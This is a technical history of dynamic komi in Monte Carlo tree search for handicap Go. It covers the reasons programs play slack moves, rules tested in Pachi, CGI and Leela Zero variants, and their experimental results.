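# Dynamic komi in Monte Carlo tree search for handicap Go

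## Why a program that maximizes its chance of winning plays slack moves

The Go programs that appeared from 2006 on chose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. They did well in close games, but when one side had a large lead they often played badly, giving points away if they were ahead and launching hopeless attacks if they were behind. A program with dynamic komi searches for its move as if the score were closer than it is. It does this by changing komi, the number of points White receives under the rules, only in its own calculations.

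### Komi and handicap stones

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a connected block of enemy stones removes that block from the board. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules, which most programs use, each side scores a point for every stone on the board and every empty point its stones enclose.

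Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets points called komi as compensation, typically 7.5 (the half point rules out ties). Komi can decide a game. Bouzy's *MCTS for Computer Go* shows a finished game on a 9-by-9 board in which Black has 44 points and White has 37. Komi brings White to 44.5, so White wins by half a point.

When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones, normally up to nine, on the board before White's first move. Komi drops to 0.5. *MCTS with Information Sharing*, Baudiš's 2011 master's thesis about the Go program Pachi, puts the value of each extra stone at about 14 points. Three extra stones plus the missing komi make a four-stone handicap worth roughly 50 points. Lopsided positions also occur in even games, but a handicap game begins with one. Starting from such positions hurt the programs' reputation, because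 people judged the state of computer Go partly by exhibition games against professionals, which were often handicap games.

### What the search counts

These programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position and explores promising branches more than the rest. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud divide each cycle of the search into four steps.

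1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of w/n + c·√(ln N / n), where n is the number of simulated games that have gone through the move, w is how many of those the player to move won, N is the number that have gone through the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried.
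2. Expand. At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position.
3. Play out. From there it plays a fast simulated game to the end, with moves that are random or follow simple rules. This is a playout.
4. Update. It adds the result to the record of every position on the path.

The program repeats this many thousands of times and then plays the move that has gathered the most playouts.

The result used in the last step can be a playout's score margin or simply whether it was a win or a loss. Early Monte Carlo programs averaged the margins, but then a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a likely narrow one. Suppose one move wins by 1 point in 90% of playouts and loses by 1 point in the rest, for an average of +0.8. Another move loses by 5 points in 85% of playouts and wins by 60 in the other 15%, for an average of +4.75. A program that averages margins picks the second move and usually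 loses. Chen (2004) had objected to this kind of evaluation before MCTS existed, arguing that a program should maximize its probability of winning rather than its territory, because a big win in tournament Go counts no more than a narrow one. Baudiš reports that MCTS programmers soon found by experiment that recording 1 for a win and 0 for a loss made the search much more robust.

### A worked example

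A program that maximizes its chance of winning has more trouble telling good moves from slack ones in lopsided positions. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the margins of the playouts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that move B is worth 5 points more than move A. The program needs more playouts to tell the two moves apart when the position is lopsided than when it is close.

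If p and q are the true win rates after moves A and B, and each move gets n playouts, the difference between the measured win rates has a standard error of √((p(1−p) + q(1−q))/n). For the true difference to equal two standard errors, n must be 4(p(1−p) + q(1−q))/(q−p)².

| Position | Win rate after A | Win rate after B | Playouts needed per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50.0% | 59.9% | about 200 |
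| 50 points ahead | 99.4% | 99.7% | about 3,500 |
| 50 points behind | 0.6% | 1.2% | about 2,000 |
| 50 points ahead, komi shifted by 50 | 50.0% | 59.9% | about 200 |

Move B is 5 points better in every row. With a 50-point lead, though, nearly all playouts are wins whichever move the program plays, and the gap in win rate shrinks from ten percentage points to a third of one. The random noise shrinks too, but the formula squares the gap, so the program needs about seventeen times as many playouts to tell the moves apart. In the tree search, when the averages are almost equal, the second term of the selection formula decides where the playouts go, and the program spreads them over many moves instead of reading a few deeply.

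The last row is dynamic komi. The program, playing Black, adds 50 points to White's score inside its search, so that a playout counts as a win only if Black would still have won after giving those points away. The margins now centre on 0 and 5 where they had centred on 50 and 55, which is exactly the even game of the first row. (Averaging the margins would take about 130 playouts in all four rows, since neither the 5-point difference nor the 20-point spread depends on who is leading. Counting wins discards a little information in a close game and most of it in a lopsided one.)

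Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician at Jena, had demonstrated the effect in a very simple game. In *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations* (Althöfer 2008), each player has one stone in a separate lane and moves it one or two squares a turn. The first to reach the end wins. In the versions he tested, moving two squares is always a best first move, and moving one is always a bad one. His program used no tree; it played a fixed number of random games after each possible move and chose the move with the best result. With 64 random games per move, and Black needing 6 squares to White's 5, Black made the bad single step at the start in none of 10,000 games. When White needed 10 squares instead, Black made it in 4,453 of 10,000 games.

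Black still won all 10,000 of those games.

### Three separate faults

A slack move, one that gives up points because the search detects no effect on the chance of winning, need not be a mistake. In the worked example, the program that is 50 points ahead loses only 0.3 percentage points of win rate by picking the worse move. Slack moves can also be mistaken for incompetence. In a 2016 forum thread, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, one player judged the program Zen very weak in the endgame, and a user called lightvector asked whether the player was just seeing the usual tendency of MCTS programs to give up points when they are ahead. The weak signal explains why programs play slack moves, but there must be another fault to explain why those moves lose games.

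One candidate is bias in the playouts. Playouts are crude games, and Couëtoux and colleagues stress that stronger playouts do not reliably make a stronger program, and that it matters more whether Black's and White's errors balance. These errors are often unbalanced. Kaitschick (2012), in *replacing dynamic komi with a scoring function*, complained that programs overvalued the centre of the board because their playouts too often killed stones that invaded it. Fernando and Müller (2013) counted the blunders in the playouts of the program Fuego and the points that each playout lost. If the playouts treat a group of stones as safe when the opponent can capture it, a win rate of 99% is false, and the program will need the points it has been giving away. Go players on the computer-go mailing list, where the programmers met, described such losses. The program has a won game and gives up a few points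 in the endgame because they don't change the result. Then it misreads a race to capture between two groups, and its lead is no longer large enough to survive losing the race.

The other possible cause is how the search models the opponent. MCTS picks the opponent's replies from the same statistics as its own moves, so it models an opponent who finds whatever the program finds. This is wrong in a handicap game, where the players are meant to differ in strength. When the program plays Black, its opponent is stronger, so its lead is less safe than its playouts suggest. When it plays White, its opponent is weaker, but the search does not favor moves that set problems only a weaker player would fail to solve.

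Which fault matters therefore depends on whether the program is ahead or behind. When it is ahead, the weak signal leads to slack moves and biased playouts turn them into losses, especially against a stronger opponent. When it is behind, the assumption about the opponent does the most damage. The position may really be lost against correct play, in which case a better count of playouts cannot find a winning move. Biased playouts make this worse. Baudiš observes that the program ought to be setting a sophisticated trap, but that the move with the highest win rate tends to be the one its playouts misjudge the most, which a human refutes easily. By contrast, a strong human who is far behind in a handicap game plays patiently and waits for errors.

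Shifting the komi directly fixes only the weak signal. The playouts stay as biased as before, although a program that has to win by 50 points in its search will at least keep a margin for its own misjudgements. Shifting the komi also does not model how a weaker player goes wrong. The 50 points that a program playing White grants itself are a lump-sum allowance for mistakes its opponent has yet to make.

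### The argument on the mailing list

According to Baudiš, the people who pressed for dynamic komi were mostly Go players who did not write programs, and programmers were sceptical. A false komi puts a deliberate inaccuracy into the search tree, and nobody had a rigorous way of choosing its size.

The objection is a good one, as we can see by changing the worked example, in which both moves had the same spread of results. Suppose instead that a program 50 points ahead can choose between a solid move, whose margins have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and an adventurous move, whose margins have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 40. The solid move almost always wins, and the adventurous one wins about 92% of the time. If the komi is shifted by 50 points, the solid move scores 50% and the adventurous one 55%. The search now separates the moves clearly, but it picks the adventurous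 one, which is more likely to lose the actual game.

Stefan Kaitschick conceded most of this in a message to the list that probably dates from 2009. He wrote that critics mainly faulted the method for losing sight of the true goal, which is to win even if only by half a point, and that the success of counting only wins and losses had supported them. But the programs' play with a large lead or deficit seemed random to him, because either every move won or every move lost. He proposed using a false komi only where the true goal gives no guidance. The program first searches normally. If the win rates of its two best moves differ by at least a fixed minimum, it plays the better one. Otherwise, it searches again with a shifted komi, considering only the moves that came within that minimum of the best. It keeps shifting the komi until the win rates of the top two moves differ by enough or the win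 rate reaches a middle range.

This solves the adventurous-move problem, because win rates of 92% and nearly 100% are not tied, so the adventurous move never enters the second search. Kaitschick himself noted that several moves may tie because they all achieve the same vital goal, in which case the tie doesn't indicate a problem. The repeated searches also take extra computing time. And because the safeguard relies on win rates from the normal search, it treats a false tie produced by biased playouts as real.

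Don Dailey, a chess programmer who by his own account was not a strong Go player, defended the programs against the charge that they try to throw points away. He said they try to win, and sometimes winning takes 40 points. But he thought handicap games need a different strategy, and in July 2011 he offered a thought experiment to show why. Suppose a program with perfect playouts plays perfectly, and has White in a handicap game it cannot win against correct play. Every move then loses, so the program has no basis for choosing among them. A naive fix is to have it maximize points, so that its position improves as the opponent makes mistakes. But if the opponent offers it a small group of stones, the program may settle for that, because its calculations still assume perfect replies to anything more ambitious. A provocative move elsewhere would have given the opponent a real chance to go wrong.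 Dailey saw the same danger in chess, where a nearly perfect engine might evaluate the game as a draw and simplify at once, giving a weaker human an easy draw.

The argument is strong because the imagined program has no noise or bias. Only the assumption about the opponent remains, and playing for points does not remove it. The argument applies much less to a program that is ahead or one with poor playouts, which all programs had in 2011.

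In reply, Kaitschick also doubted that White should grant itself more komi as its win rate falls. He preferred to evaluate each position at several values of komi and add up the win rates, with more weight on the lower values. Each value of komi at which a playout wins adds to its reward, so the reward rises in steps with the score, and the weights set the size of each step.

Ben Shoemaker, another contributor to the list, thought that the two camps' dispute had no general answer. With a perfect evaluation, maximizing wins and maximizing points both lead to perfect play. Real evaluations are imperfect, and he suspected that they tend to be optimistic, counting points that later play does not deliver. This error does more harm to a program that maximizes points than to one that counts only wins, which would explain why counting only wins had worked better so far. Nobody had shown, however,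 that a mixture of the two must always be weaker, and the best mixture might differ from one evaluation function to the next. On this view, whether a false komi helps depends on how a particular program's estimates go wrong, so it has to be tested in each program. That seems right, and it is a better reason for the programmers' caution than the appeal to the true goal.

### Adjusting komi by hand

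The name was in use by September 2008, when Althöfer's report on his racing game mentioned "dynamic komi", in quotation marks, as a way to make the search always treat the game as close. The same report quotes the Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who doubted less and less that the effect existed and weakened play. Althöfer (2012), a note in the *ICGA Journal*, returned to the history of the name and to dynamic komi that a human operates by hand. In it, Althöfer offered 1,000 euros for the first program to win three games out of five against the 1998 version of the program Many Faces of Go while giving it 29 handicap stones. The computer scientist Martin Müller had once won a single game at that handicap, by 6 points. Althöfer wrote that dynamic komi had enabled Monte Carlo programs to deal with handicaps. Nobody had claimed the prize when the offer expired at the end of 2020.

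Some analysts already routinely adjusted the komi by hand. The website Igo Hatsuyōron 120 documents work from 2009 to 2011 on a famously difficult problem from an eighteenth-century Japanese collection, with Go programs as assistants. The analysts ran each position several times under different komi, partly to find the program's estimate of the score, which could be far from their own. A later page, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2015), tabulates the win percentages that Many Faces of Go gave to candidate moves and takes the komi at which these cross 50% as the program's estimate. At a komi of 7.5, the candidates all had win percentages between 38% and 40%.

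To get useful suggestions, the analysts advised making the program "believe" that it was slightly behind but could still catch up. Althöfer's program also played best when the position was balanced or a little worse for the player to move. The right komi changed during play, so the analysts had to find it again along each line, and working through the full tree of variations took them several months each time.

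## Dynamic komi in Pachi, 2011

The effect of a false komi may depend on how a particular program's estimates go wrong, so it has to be tested in games played by that program. Petr Baudiš ran such tests in 2011 with Pachi, an open-source program that held an amateur rank of 1 dan on an internet Go server when it ran on a single machine. In his thesis and the *ICGA Journal* paper that followed, he compared several rules for setting the komi.

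During his research, he found that two other programmers already used such rules. Both had described them on the mailing list in February 2010. David Fotland's Many Faces of Go lowered its komi steadily during a handicap game, and Hiroshi Yamashita's Aya set its komi from the average score of its playouts, with good results. Dynamic komi also had a use beyond handicap games. Fotland (2015), in *Strong engine that maximizes score*, wrote that it kept a version of Many Faces from giving up points in the endgame, though he had left it out of the released version 12.

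### Linear komi

Baudiš's simplest rule applies only to handicap games and ignores what happens on the board:

komi = 7 × stones × (1 − move/200)

With six handicap stones, Pachi's search gives White 42 extra points at the start of the game, 21 at move 100 and none from move 200 on. The extra points make simulated games harder for Pachi to win when it plays Black and easier when it plays White. Games played to the end usually last more than 200 moves, so Pachi plays the last part using the real score.

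At 14 points for each extra stone, a six-stone handicap is worth about 77 points, and the rule compensates for only a little over half of that. Baudiš concluded that partial compensation works best, but the evidence for 7 points per stone is weak, because values from 4 to 14 gave much the same results.

### Score-based komi

The score-based rule follows the playouts. After a batch of them, Pachi takes the average score margin, with the current komi already counted, and moves the komi by a fraction f of it:

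new komi = old komi + f × average margin

f = 1 / (1 + e^(20 × (filled − 0.75)))

Here "filled" is the share of the board's intersections that hold stones. Suppose Pachi is winning its playouts by an average of 30 points. Early in the game f is nearly 1, so the komi rises by the full 30 points and the average margin in the next batch should be about zero. When the board is three quarters full, f is 0.5 and the komi rises by 15 points. When the board is 90% full, the komi rises by only 1.4 points.

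The thesis has a plus sign in front of the 0.75, which must be a misprint, because f would then be about 0.0000003 on an empty board and even smaller later, and the komi would never move. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, use the formula with a minus. They justify reducing the fraction as the game goes on by saying that win rates are less precise early in the game and so need more correction from the komi.

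Baudiš multiplies *changes* in the komi by f, so a large komi from the middle game stays in force once f has fallen to nearly zero. Pachi may then search for a 20-point win in the endgame when half a point would be enough. Wu and colleagues instead add the fraction of the average margin to the game's real komi, so the shift fades as the game ends.

### Value-based komi

The value-based rule ignores the score and looks at the win rate in the current position. After each batch of playouts, Pachi does one of three things:

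- If the win rate is below 45%, it lowers the komi against itself by one point. If that komi was above zero, it also records the old value as a ceiling.
- If the win rate is between 45% and 50%, it leaves the komi alone.
- If the win rate is above 50%, it raises the komi against itself by one point, unless that would take it up to the ceiling.

Baudiš called the ceiling a ratchet. He added it because the komi would otherwise oscillate late in the game. Once the score is nearly settled, Pachi may win almost every playout with a komi of 11 and lose most of them with a komi of 12, so that no value puts the win rate between 45% and 50%. With the ratchet, the komi reaches 12 once, drops to 11 and stays there. (The printed pseudocode checks the komi before raising it rather than after, so it would let the komi climb back to 12. Baudiš's description in words rules this out.)

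The ratchet applies only when the komi puts Pachi at a disadvantage. When Pachi is behind and gives itself extra points, Baudiš wanted it to keep trying fewer, even if the win rate dipped again, so that it would not settle into a lost position.

He also tried letting the ceiling expire after some moves, but to his surprise, keeping it for the whole game worked best. With a permanent ceiling, Pachi can use a komi that counts against it while it is ahead, but each setback permanently lowers the ceiling, and once the lead is gone Pachi can only use a komi that favours it. The best target was also slightly below even, which matches what the analysts of the eighteenth-century problem had found by hand.

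The score-based and value-based situational rules were unstable at the start of a game, so Pachi used linear komi for the first 20 moves. It capped komi in its own favour at 30 points, because with 100 points its search would no longer reflect the real position. Thirty points is far less than a six-stone handicap is worth, so a program giving six stones still starts its search well behind. After an estimated 95% of the game, Pachi allowed no komi in its own favour, because the extra points would make its decisions about resigning unreliable.

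Holding the win rate steady means that the komi, rather than the win rate, shows who is ahead. The komi also gives a rough bound on the score margin.

### Changing the komi in the middle of a search

Pachi could keep one komi for a whole move and adjust it for the next, as Aya did, or divide the search for each move into slices and adjust the komi after each slice while building the same tree. Baudiš found slices significantly better, because Pachi could reach a suitable komi while it was still choosing the move. Steps of one point worked best. Running a separate search for every trial komi would have taken much longer. In the thread in which Fotland wrote, Darren Cook estimated that finding the balancing komi this way takes about ten times as long as a normal search.

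Keeping one tree seems risky, however, because each move's win rate then mixes playouts judged under different komi, and a win under one might have been a loss under another. In the worked example with a 50-point lead, move B is 5 points better than move A. If A received 1,000 playouts with no shift and B received 1,000 after a sudden shift of 50 points, A would have a win rate of 99.4% and B would have 59.9%. A would need about 4,000 more playouts under the new komi before its average fell below B's.

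Baudiš saw no such damage. He conjectured that MCTS trees tolerate shifts in the evaluation function, and that a program plays better if it changes the evaluation mid-search to make the results more even, despite the inconsistent values this leaves in the tree.

Baudiš had two pieces of evidence on whether mixing values from different komi does harm. The first was the success of the slices, which shows that the gain in resolution outweighed any harm from mixing, but not that there was no harm. The second came from linear komi. Pachi normally computed it from the move number where each playout began, so the komi for a given position never changed, even when Pachi kept part of the tree for its next move. Baudiš tried using the komi of the current position for all playouts instead, which mixes values in the part that Pachi keeps, and measured no significant loss of strength. This was a mild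 test, since with six stones the linear komi changes by only about a fifth of a point per move.

Small changes in komi probably explain much of the resilience. In the worked example, one point of komi changes a win rate by at most two percentage points, so the old playouts are only slightly out of date. The search also sends most of its new playouts to the leading moves, whose averages matter most. Neither effect would protect a program that changed its komi by 50 points at once.

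### Results in even games

Baudiš tested the situational rules on the 19-by-19 board, against Pachi without dynamic komi and against GNU Go, an older kind of program that does not use MCTS. Most games allowed 3.6 minutes of thinking time in total.

| Pachi's komi | Opponent | Minutes per game | Pachi's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2 |
| Score-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 26.3% ± 2.0 |
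| Value-based | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29.0% ± 2.6 |
| Score-based | Pachi, none | 3.6 | 46.0% ± 2.0 |
| Score-based | Pachi, value-based | 3.6 | 43.4% ± 1.8 |
| Value-based | Pachi, none | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Value-based | Pachi, none | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Value-based | Pachi, none | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Value-based | Pachi, none | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The score-based rule made Pachi weaker, perhaps partly because the komi stays frozen in the endgame, though Baudiš did not test this. The value-based rule made Pachi stronger against itself, but its gain against GNU Go, from 27.3% to 29%, is well within the margins of error. Baudiš believed the rule also slightly improved play against GNU Go, based on many other tests he had run during development.

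He also concluded that the advantage in self-play grows with thinking time, but the figures support this only weakly. The rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is barely larger than the two results' combined margin of error, and the extra ten minutes after that added nothing.

### Results in handicap games

The gains were larger in handicap games. Both linear and value-based komi brought a major improvement when Pachi played Black with a handicap of one to six stones against GNU Go at level 10. Linear komi takes only a few lines of code, so he recommended it to anyone who wanted a quick gain against stronger opponents.

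Pachi was still not good at using its handicap stones. Baudiš gave the same handicaps to GNU Go at level 1, a weaker setting, and it did better against GNU Go at level 10 than any version of Pachi did. This may be partly because GNU Go was playing against itself, though Baudiš could not tell how much that mattered. The result still suggests that dynamic komi had closed only some of the gap between MCTS and the older kind of program in such games.

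When Pachi played White and gave handicap stones to GNU Go level 1, value-based komi helped but linear komi did not. A likely explanation is that linear komi removes White's extra komi on a fixed schedule, whether or not Black has made the mistakes it was meant to account for, while value-based komi keeps it in place until White has caught up. Kaitschick had expressed doubt on the mailing list about White granting itself more komi as its win rate falls. The value-based rule does this, up to 30 points, and it worked at least against a weak opponent.

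That year Pachi, running on a cluster of machines, also beat the top professional Zhou Junxun with a seven-stone handicap. Zhou resigned after 120 moves. One game is not enough to determine how much dynamic komi contributed.

### A replacement within months

Baudiš recommended the value-based rule as the best general method, but he soon gave it up. In slides for a conference in November 2011, Baudiš and Gailly (2011), in *Pachi*, noted that it had "seemed promising, but scaling problems". Jean-loup Gailly was the program's other main developer. The same slides asked researchers to avoid self-play experiments, and the conference paper gives an example of how much they exaggerate: doubling the number of processor cores from one to two gained Pachi 380 rating points against itself but only 150 against a different program. All the evidence that the value-based rule improved with thinking time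 had come from self-play. (Wu and colleagues later found that it failed for another reason in a program with a value network.)

In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) called the replacement linear adaptive komi. It starts with linear komi for a fixed number of moves. After that, Pachi raises the komi against itself only when its win rate is above 85%, and aims to keep the win rate between 80% and 85%. Baudiš and Gailly considered this simpler and more robust than the value-based rule.

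The higher target avoids much of the trouble with a false komi. In the earlier example, the search wrongly chose the adventurous move over the solid one when the komi lowered the solid move's win rate to 50%. When the komi lowers it only to 85%, the adventurous move has a win rate of about 65%, so the search chooses the solid move.

The loss of resolution is modest. In the example of moves A and B, a komi that puts the worse move at 85% lets the program tell the two apart with about 340 playouts each, compared with 200 in an even position and 3,500 with no shift. Like Kaitschick's proposal of a second search to break ties, linear adaptive komi keeps the program playing for the real goal until it has nearly achieved it.

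By this time Baudiš and Gailly also cared about how Pachi's play looked. Without the new rule, they wrote, Pachi often steered towards a half-point win with moves that people found silly. Pachi had earlier discouraged this by basing 4% of each playout's reward on the size of the score. Linear adaptive komi now served that purpose too, and the slides describe the resulting play as "point-hungry in endgame".

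### Evening the game with a second board

Every rule for dynamic komi has to estimate how large the lead is. Nakamura and Ishida (2015), in *Finding Optimal Variations using Difference Games in MCTS*, removed the need for this estimate by using the difference game from combinatorial game theory, the branch of mathematics that analyses a game as a sum of independent parts. Their method adds a second board with the same position but the colours reversed, and the total score of both boards decides the winner. If Black leads on one board, White leads by the same amount on the other. The combined game is exactly even, since the second player can always tie by copying each move on the opposite board.

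Their program searches this double game with modified playouts:

1. The player to move must make the first move on the original board.
2. The opponent may reply on either board, but may not copy that first move.
3. After that, both sides play freely on either board until both pass.
4. The program adds up the scores of the two boards to decide who won.

They built the method into an open-source Go library, libEGO, and tested it on 14 endgame problems, most of them adapted from a Go magazine. Each problem came in two versions. In the close version only the best move wins the game, and in the decided version Black wins whatever Black plays. Each program tried every version 100 times. Averaging their results over the problems gives these rates of finding the best move:

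| Program | Close versions | Decided versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi, no dynamic komi | 100% | 48% |
| Pachi, dynamic komi | 98% | 62% |
| libEGO, ordinary search | 99% | 43% |
| libEGO, difference game | 66% | 71% |

Dynamic komi improved Pachi's play in the decided positions but made it slightly worse in the close ones, where a wrong move loses the game. Most of the decline came from two problems, in which Pachi's success rate fell from 100% to 93% and 84%. The sceptics on the mailing list had predicted this kind of error. The difference game did even better in the decided positions. It solved two problems in at least 83% of attempts, while Pachi always failed them with or without dynamic komi. But it missed a third of the best moves in the close positions and took about 7.5 times as long for the same number of playouts.

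Nakamura and Ishida thought the method itself caused some of the failures. An endgame position usually consists of several separate areas, and the better of two moves in one area can depend on what is left to play in the others. In the double game, a mirror image cancels each of those other areas, so the search loses the information it needs to choose between the two moves.

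## Value networks and Leela Zero, 2016 to 2019

All of these methods need playouts that end in a score, because a program searches under a different komi by changing how it counts the finished boards. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 with the help of a value network, a neural network that estimates the win rate of a position without playing it out. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from games the program had played against itself, using only the winner at a komi of 7.5. The network has no input for komi and does not estimate the score, so a program cannot adjust its estimate for a different komi in the same way.

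AlphaGo still ran playouts and averaged their results with the network's estimate, so a false komi could have changed half of its evaluation. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no playouts. Both programs maximized the win rate, so they still played slack moves when far ahead.

### DeepZenGo against Mi Yuting

A network trained at one komi can also misjudge ordinary games. In March 2017 DeepZenGo, a version of Zen with neural networks, lost to the professional Mi Yuting in the World Go Championship, under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. Morawiecki (2017) reported in *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, a post to the computer-go list, that at one point in the endgame the program had estimated its chance of winning at 84% when it was already 2 or 3 points behind. Hideki Kato, one of its developers, replied that his team had trained the value network under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. They knew that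 this caused errors in close games, but had expected such games to be too rare to matter.

The wrong komi causes an error of one point, and the different counting under Japanese rules can add another. Kato's explanation therefore accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of the misjudgement.

The next day the team set the komi in the playouts to 5.5. Wu and colleagues explain that averaging these playouts with a network trained at 7.5 made the program act roughly as if the komi were 6.5. Kato thought this worked, but DeepZenGo lost again after giving away points in the endgame. He traced this loss to a different error, which no choice of komi could fix. The program had treated three black stones as dead when White could not capture them.

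Other programmers on the list suggested giving the network komi as an input, or separate outputs for different komi values. Gian-Carlo Pascutto answered that the hard part was getting training games at each komi. Someone asked why the same games could not be rescored with a different komi. Pascutto replied by asking whether a player half a point behind doesn't play differently from one half a point ahead.

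### A network with 41 outputs

Wu and colleagues trained a network with 41 outputs, which estimate Black's win rate at every komi from −12.5 to 27.5 in steps of one point. For training data, their program played 30 million games against itself. It continued each game until it was clear who owned every point, because they needed the final margin as well as the winner. They then scored each game at all 41 komi values: if Black finished n points ahead on the board, the game counted as a win for Black at every komi below n and as a loss at every komi above n.

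In one example, Black finishes 3 points ahead on the board. The table gives some of the labels from this game, with the trained network's estimates for an earlier position.

| Komi | Label for Black | Estimated win rate for Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Win | 60.0% |
| 2.5 | Win | 59.9% |
| 3.5 | Loss | 51.2% |
| 5.5 | Loss | 42.4% |
| 6.5 | Loss | 42.4% |
| 7.5 | Loss | 34.0% |

The estimates come in pairs because the board has 361 points. Under Chinese rules, this makes the difference between the two sides' scores almost always odd. Black almost never leads by exactly 6, so a komi of 5.5 almost always gives the same winner as 6.5. But Black can lead by exactly 7, so raising the komi from 6.5 to 7.5 lowers Black's estimated win rate by eight percentage points here. A network with one output cannot reflect this change.

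The outputs also allow a new rule for dynamic komi, which Wu and colleagues built into their program CGI:

1. For each komi, average the network's win rate with that of the playouts.
2. If the win rate at the real komi is between 45% and 55%, use the real komi.
3. Otherwise, find the closest komi that brings the win rate back to that range. This is the target.
4. Move from the real komi towards the target by the fraction f = 1 / (1 + e^(8 × (move/361 − 0.45))).

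Suppose the real komi is 7.5 and Black's win rate is 57% at a komi of 10.5 and 53% at 11.5. The target is then 11.5, four points above the real komi. At move 100, f is 0.80, so CGI searches with a komi of about 10.7. At move 250, f is 0.13, so the komi is about 8.0. CGI can reach a distant target in one step, whereas Pachi's value-based rule moved the komi one point at a time.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule against an older version of CGI, with one second per move and 250 games per setting. The new version played White and gave one to four handicap stones. The table shows the new version's wins, with 95% error margins.

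| Handicap | No dynamic komi | New rule | Score-based, from playouts | Value-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 stone | 74.0% ± 5.5 | 80.0% ± 5.0 | 76.0% ± 5.3 | 71.6% ± 5.6 |
| 2 stones | 50.0% ± 6.2 | 57.2% ± 6.2 | 58.0% ± 6.1 | 46.8% ± 6.2 |
| 3 stones | 30.4% ± 5.7 | 41.6% ± 6.1 | 38.0% ± 6.0 | 30.4% ± 5.7 |
| 4 stones | 10.8% ± 3.9 | 18.4% ± 4.8 | 22.0% ± 5.2 | 9.2% ± 3.6 |

All four results were higher with the new rule, and their average rose from 41.3% to 49.3%, a gain of 8 points with an error margin of about 4. Individually, only the gains at three and four stones exceed their error margins. In even games the rule made no measurable difference (83.2% against 80.8%).

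The two rules from Pachi ranked in the opposite order here. The score-based rule, which had weakened Pachi in even games, did nearly as well as the new one, while the value-based rule gave no gain. Wu and colleagues attribute the value-based rule's failure to its one-point steps. They argue that the rule adjusts too slowly because each point of komi changes the network's win rate much more than the win rate from playouts. They report no test with larger steps, which would have checked this explanation.

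Most of the gain disappeared when CGI used a network with a single output and could shift the komi only in its playouts. The new rule then averaged 41.9% over the four handicaps and the score-based rule 42.8%, about the same as the 41-output network without dynamic komi. This comparison probably understates the benefit of shifting the komi in playouts, because the single-output network was weaker. It won only 32.4% of 500 even games without dynamic komi against the full network, which also predicts who will own each point. Wu and colleagues give no handicap results for the single-output network without dynamic komi.

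Extra outputs do not correct the assumption that both players are equally strong. On an empty board with a komi of 0.5, the network gave Black a 63% chance of winning. In 10,000 human games at that komi on the KGS server, Black won only 39.9%, because White was usually the stronger player.

### What Leela Zero did with handicaps

Wu and colleagues also measured how much harm the wrong komi does in ordinary games. They took 2,630 games that Black had won by half a point at a komi of 6.5, went back ten moves from the end, and had CGI play the rest against itself. The side using the output for 6.5 beat the side using the output for 7.5 in only 51.5% of the games. The difference is small partly because accurate playouts at 6.5 can still find the winning move when a network trained at 7.5 rates every move as lost.

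Leela Zero, Pascutto's open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, did not use playouts. Volunteers generated its training games on their own computers, all at a komi of 7.5, and the network learned only from wins and losses. The official program had no setting for another komi and searched handicap games like any others. Its documentation still lists a feature for handicap play as a to-do item. *SAI*, a paper by Morandin, Amato, Pascutto and colleagues, says that programs of this type play badly in handicap games and are unusable at a komi of 6.5.

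Volunteers found a way to get other values of komi from the same network. Its inputs describe the stones as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Two more inputs, one for Black and one for White, mark whose turn it is. The input for the player to move is 1 and the other is 0. Since the colours are otherwise interchangeable, these two inputs mainly indicate whether the player to move receives or gives 7.5 points. Setting both to 0.5 should therefore represent a komi of zero. With White to move and a komi of 0.5, linear interpolation would set White's input to 8/15 and Black's to 7/15.

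The network had trained only on colour inputs of 0 and 1, so values in between were not guaranteed to give sensible results. Smaller networks reportedly did give them, while some of the later and larger ones produced nonsense. Handicap games need inputs outside that range, because a few stones are worth far more than 7.5 points. *Leela Master Weight* (pangafu, 2018) describes an engine that combines dynamic komi with this use of the colour inputs, and its example settings start from a value of 82.5. If that value is a komi on the same straight line, the two inputs would have to be 6 and −5.

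The user is meant to adjust the starting value until White's win rate at its first move is 15%, so White still begins well behind, as it did with Pachi's partial compensation. pangafu also trained networks for this use and warned that ordinary ones might become much weaker at any komi other than 7.5.

The evidence that these versions worked is thin:

- Uberdude (2018), in *Experimental LeelaZero*, used an early version, by the programmer alreadydone, to analyse a historical game without komi. It gave Black a 60% chance at the start, close to the 63% from Wu and colleagues' network. Another user wrote that it had beaten a top professional who had four stones, but Uberdude could not find the game. A third linked to a handicap game, apparently by the same version, with moves that a weak amateur might play.
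- pangafu lists 16 games in which one network gave two to four stones to versions of Zen and to another network derived from Leela Zero. It won 11 of them, including 5 of the 8 at four stones. The hardware and the opponents' settings varied from game to game.
- In *Handicap go with LZ variable komi* (2019), a user reported that a dynamic-komi version had won 70% of its games while giving GNU Go nine stones. This was 7 games out of 10. The user hoped that four times as much search would bring the figure near 100%, but another ten-game match with that setting also ended 7–3.

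Even 14 wins in 20 games are consistent with a true win rate from about 46% to 88%. None of the three gives results for the official Leela Zero at the same handicaps, so they do not show how much dynamic komi added.

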